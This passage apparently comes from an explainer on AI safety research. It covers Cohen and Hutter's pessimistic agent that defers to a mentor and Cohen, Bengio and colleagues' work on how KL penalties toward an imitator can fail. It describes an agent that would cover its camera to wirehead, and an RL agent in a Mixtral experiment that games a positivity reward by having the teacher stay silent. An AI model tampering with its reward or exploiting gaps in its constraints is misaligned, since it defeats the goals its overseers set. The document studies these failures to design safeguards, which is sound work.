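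| Plan | A (probability 0.6) | B (0.3) | C (0.1) | Worst case, $\beta=0.5$ | Worst case, $\beta=0.8$ | Worst case, $\beta=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.6** |
| Untested method | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | **0.8** | 0.1 |
| Cover the camera | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | **1** | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At $\beta=0.5$, the agent considers only A and covers the camera. At $\beta=0.8$, it adds B, which makes covering the camera unattractive, so it tries the untested method. At $\beta=0.95$, it considers all three models and keeps to the usual method.

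An ordinary Bayesian agent would briefly cover the camera to find out whether A is true. The pessimistic agent at $\beta=0.8$ would not, because in B the test has a drawback and no benefit. This protection disappears if B and C are too improbable. If their combined probability were only 0.01, even the agent with $\beta=0.95$ would cover the camera. Cohen and Hutter present their argument about wireheading as informal and ask for more rigor before anyone relies on it.

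### When the pessimistic agent asks its mentor

Pessimism alone could keep the agent on the usual method forever, so it sometimes lets a mentor choose. At each step, the agent samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor according to their probabilities. It defers if the mentor's value in that world exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. Suppose $\beta=0.95$, and the agent samples world A and a mentor model that would use the untested method. The mentor's value is 0.8 and the agent's worst-case value is 0.6. If the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 0.1. If the mentor then uses the untested method without an accident, C becomes less probable, and the agent may start using the method itself.

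Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring approaches 0. They give no time limit for this, because an environment may contain traps that make one impossible to guarantee.

Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened before. With probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

the agent never takes the action that makes $E$ happen for the first time. The proof uses a copy of the true world that is identical until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Until then, no observation can distinguish the two, so the copy's probability remains a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the true model's. If $\beta$ is high enough to include the copy, any plan that causes $E$ immediately has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore chooses another plan, or defers if every plan is worth 0.

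This works even if the designers cannot describe $E$, but it may require extreme pessimism. If $c_E=2^{-10}$ and $w(\mu)=0.5$, a 99 percent guarantee requires a $\beta$ of about 0.999995. The theorem also assumes that the true world is among the models, that true rewards are always above some positive minimum, and that checking for $E$ does not take too much computation. Because the theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, an agent pessimistic enough to avoid new kinds of disaster may also avoid new cures.

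The theorem covers only the final action that makes $E$ happen. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads brings a reward of 1 and tails 0.5. They prove that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of $\beta$. An observer will therefore eventually become 99 percent sure that the choices do not come from a fair coin, which would probably never happen if the mentor always chose. If the theorem covers this event and $\beta$ is close to 1, the mentor nearly always makes the choice that finally convinces the observer. The agent can thus bring the world close to an unprecedented event that an ordinary action by the mentor then completes.

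### Why staying close to an imitator can fail

Developers of language models use a simpler restriction. They train a base model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from it. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\rho$ the base model's. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy under such a penalty multiplies each answer's base probability by the exponential of its reward, up to scaling. Suppose an answer has a base probability of 0.001 and a reward of 10, while all others have a reward of 0. Its new probability is about 96 percent. If its base probability were 0, it would stay at 0, so safety depends on which actions the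 base model rules out completely.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that limiting an agent's departures from a model of a person can fail to limit its departures from the person, because the model may consider possible something the person might never do. Suppose a person never presses a certain button, but the model presses it 1 percent of the time. An agent that copies the model exactly has a divergence of 0 from the model but an infinite divergence from the person.

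The problem is worse for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which is a mixture of all computable models of the person. For every program that describes the person's behavior, another matches it until some unprecedented event and then maximizes reward. Both fit the past equally well, so if the switch takes 30 extra bits of code, such behavior has at least about a billionth of the imitator's total weight. An agent that adopts this behavior then diverges from the imitator by at most 30 bits in total, or about 21 nats (the unit in the formula above), however long the behavior continues.

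More training data helps very little, because it only forces the agent to wait for an event that has still not occurred. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The researchers tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The agent played a teacher and received a reward for how positive the student's replies sounded. The base model wrote the student's lines and served as the imitator. They limited the agent's total divergence over a conversation to 10 or 20 nats.

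With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student's empty replies counted as neutral and brought a reward of 0.5 each. The agent used much of its budget early to establish the silence and needed little more to maintain it. With 10 nats, it did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the base model's conversations better than those of the 10-nat agents in about 85 percent of comparisons, and better than those of the 20-nat agents in about 89 percent.

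A divergence of 10 nats roughly means that the agent's typical behavior has a probability of one in 22,000 under the base model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from human behavior than from the base model. The experiment supports the claim that agents exploit simple behavior that an imitator fails to rule out, but does not show that the best way to maximize reward is generally simple.

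Their remedy is to make the imitator pessimistic. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the mentor assigns to it. Suppose three models give working, resting and pressing the button the following probabilities:

| Model of the mentor | Work | Rest | Press the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0 |

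The imitator's probabilities add up to 0.78, and it asks the mentor for help the remaining 22 percent of the time. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, any policy within a given divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the mentor. An agent with a finite budget would therefore never press the button if the mentor never does.

Such an agent sometimes has to wait for a person, though less often as it learns, and it may miss superhuman strategies that look nothing like human behavior. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of the imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might lack the one model that would have ruled out the harmful action.
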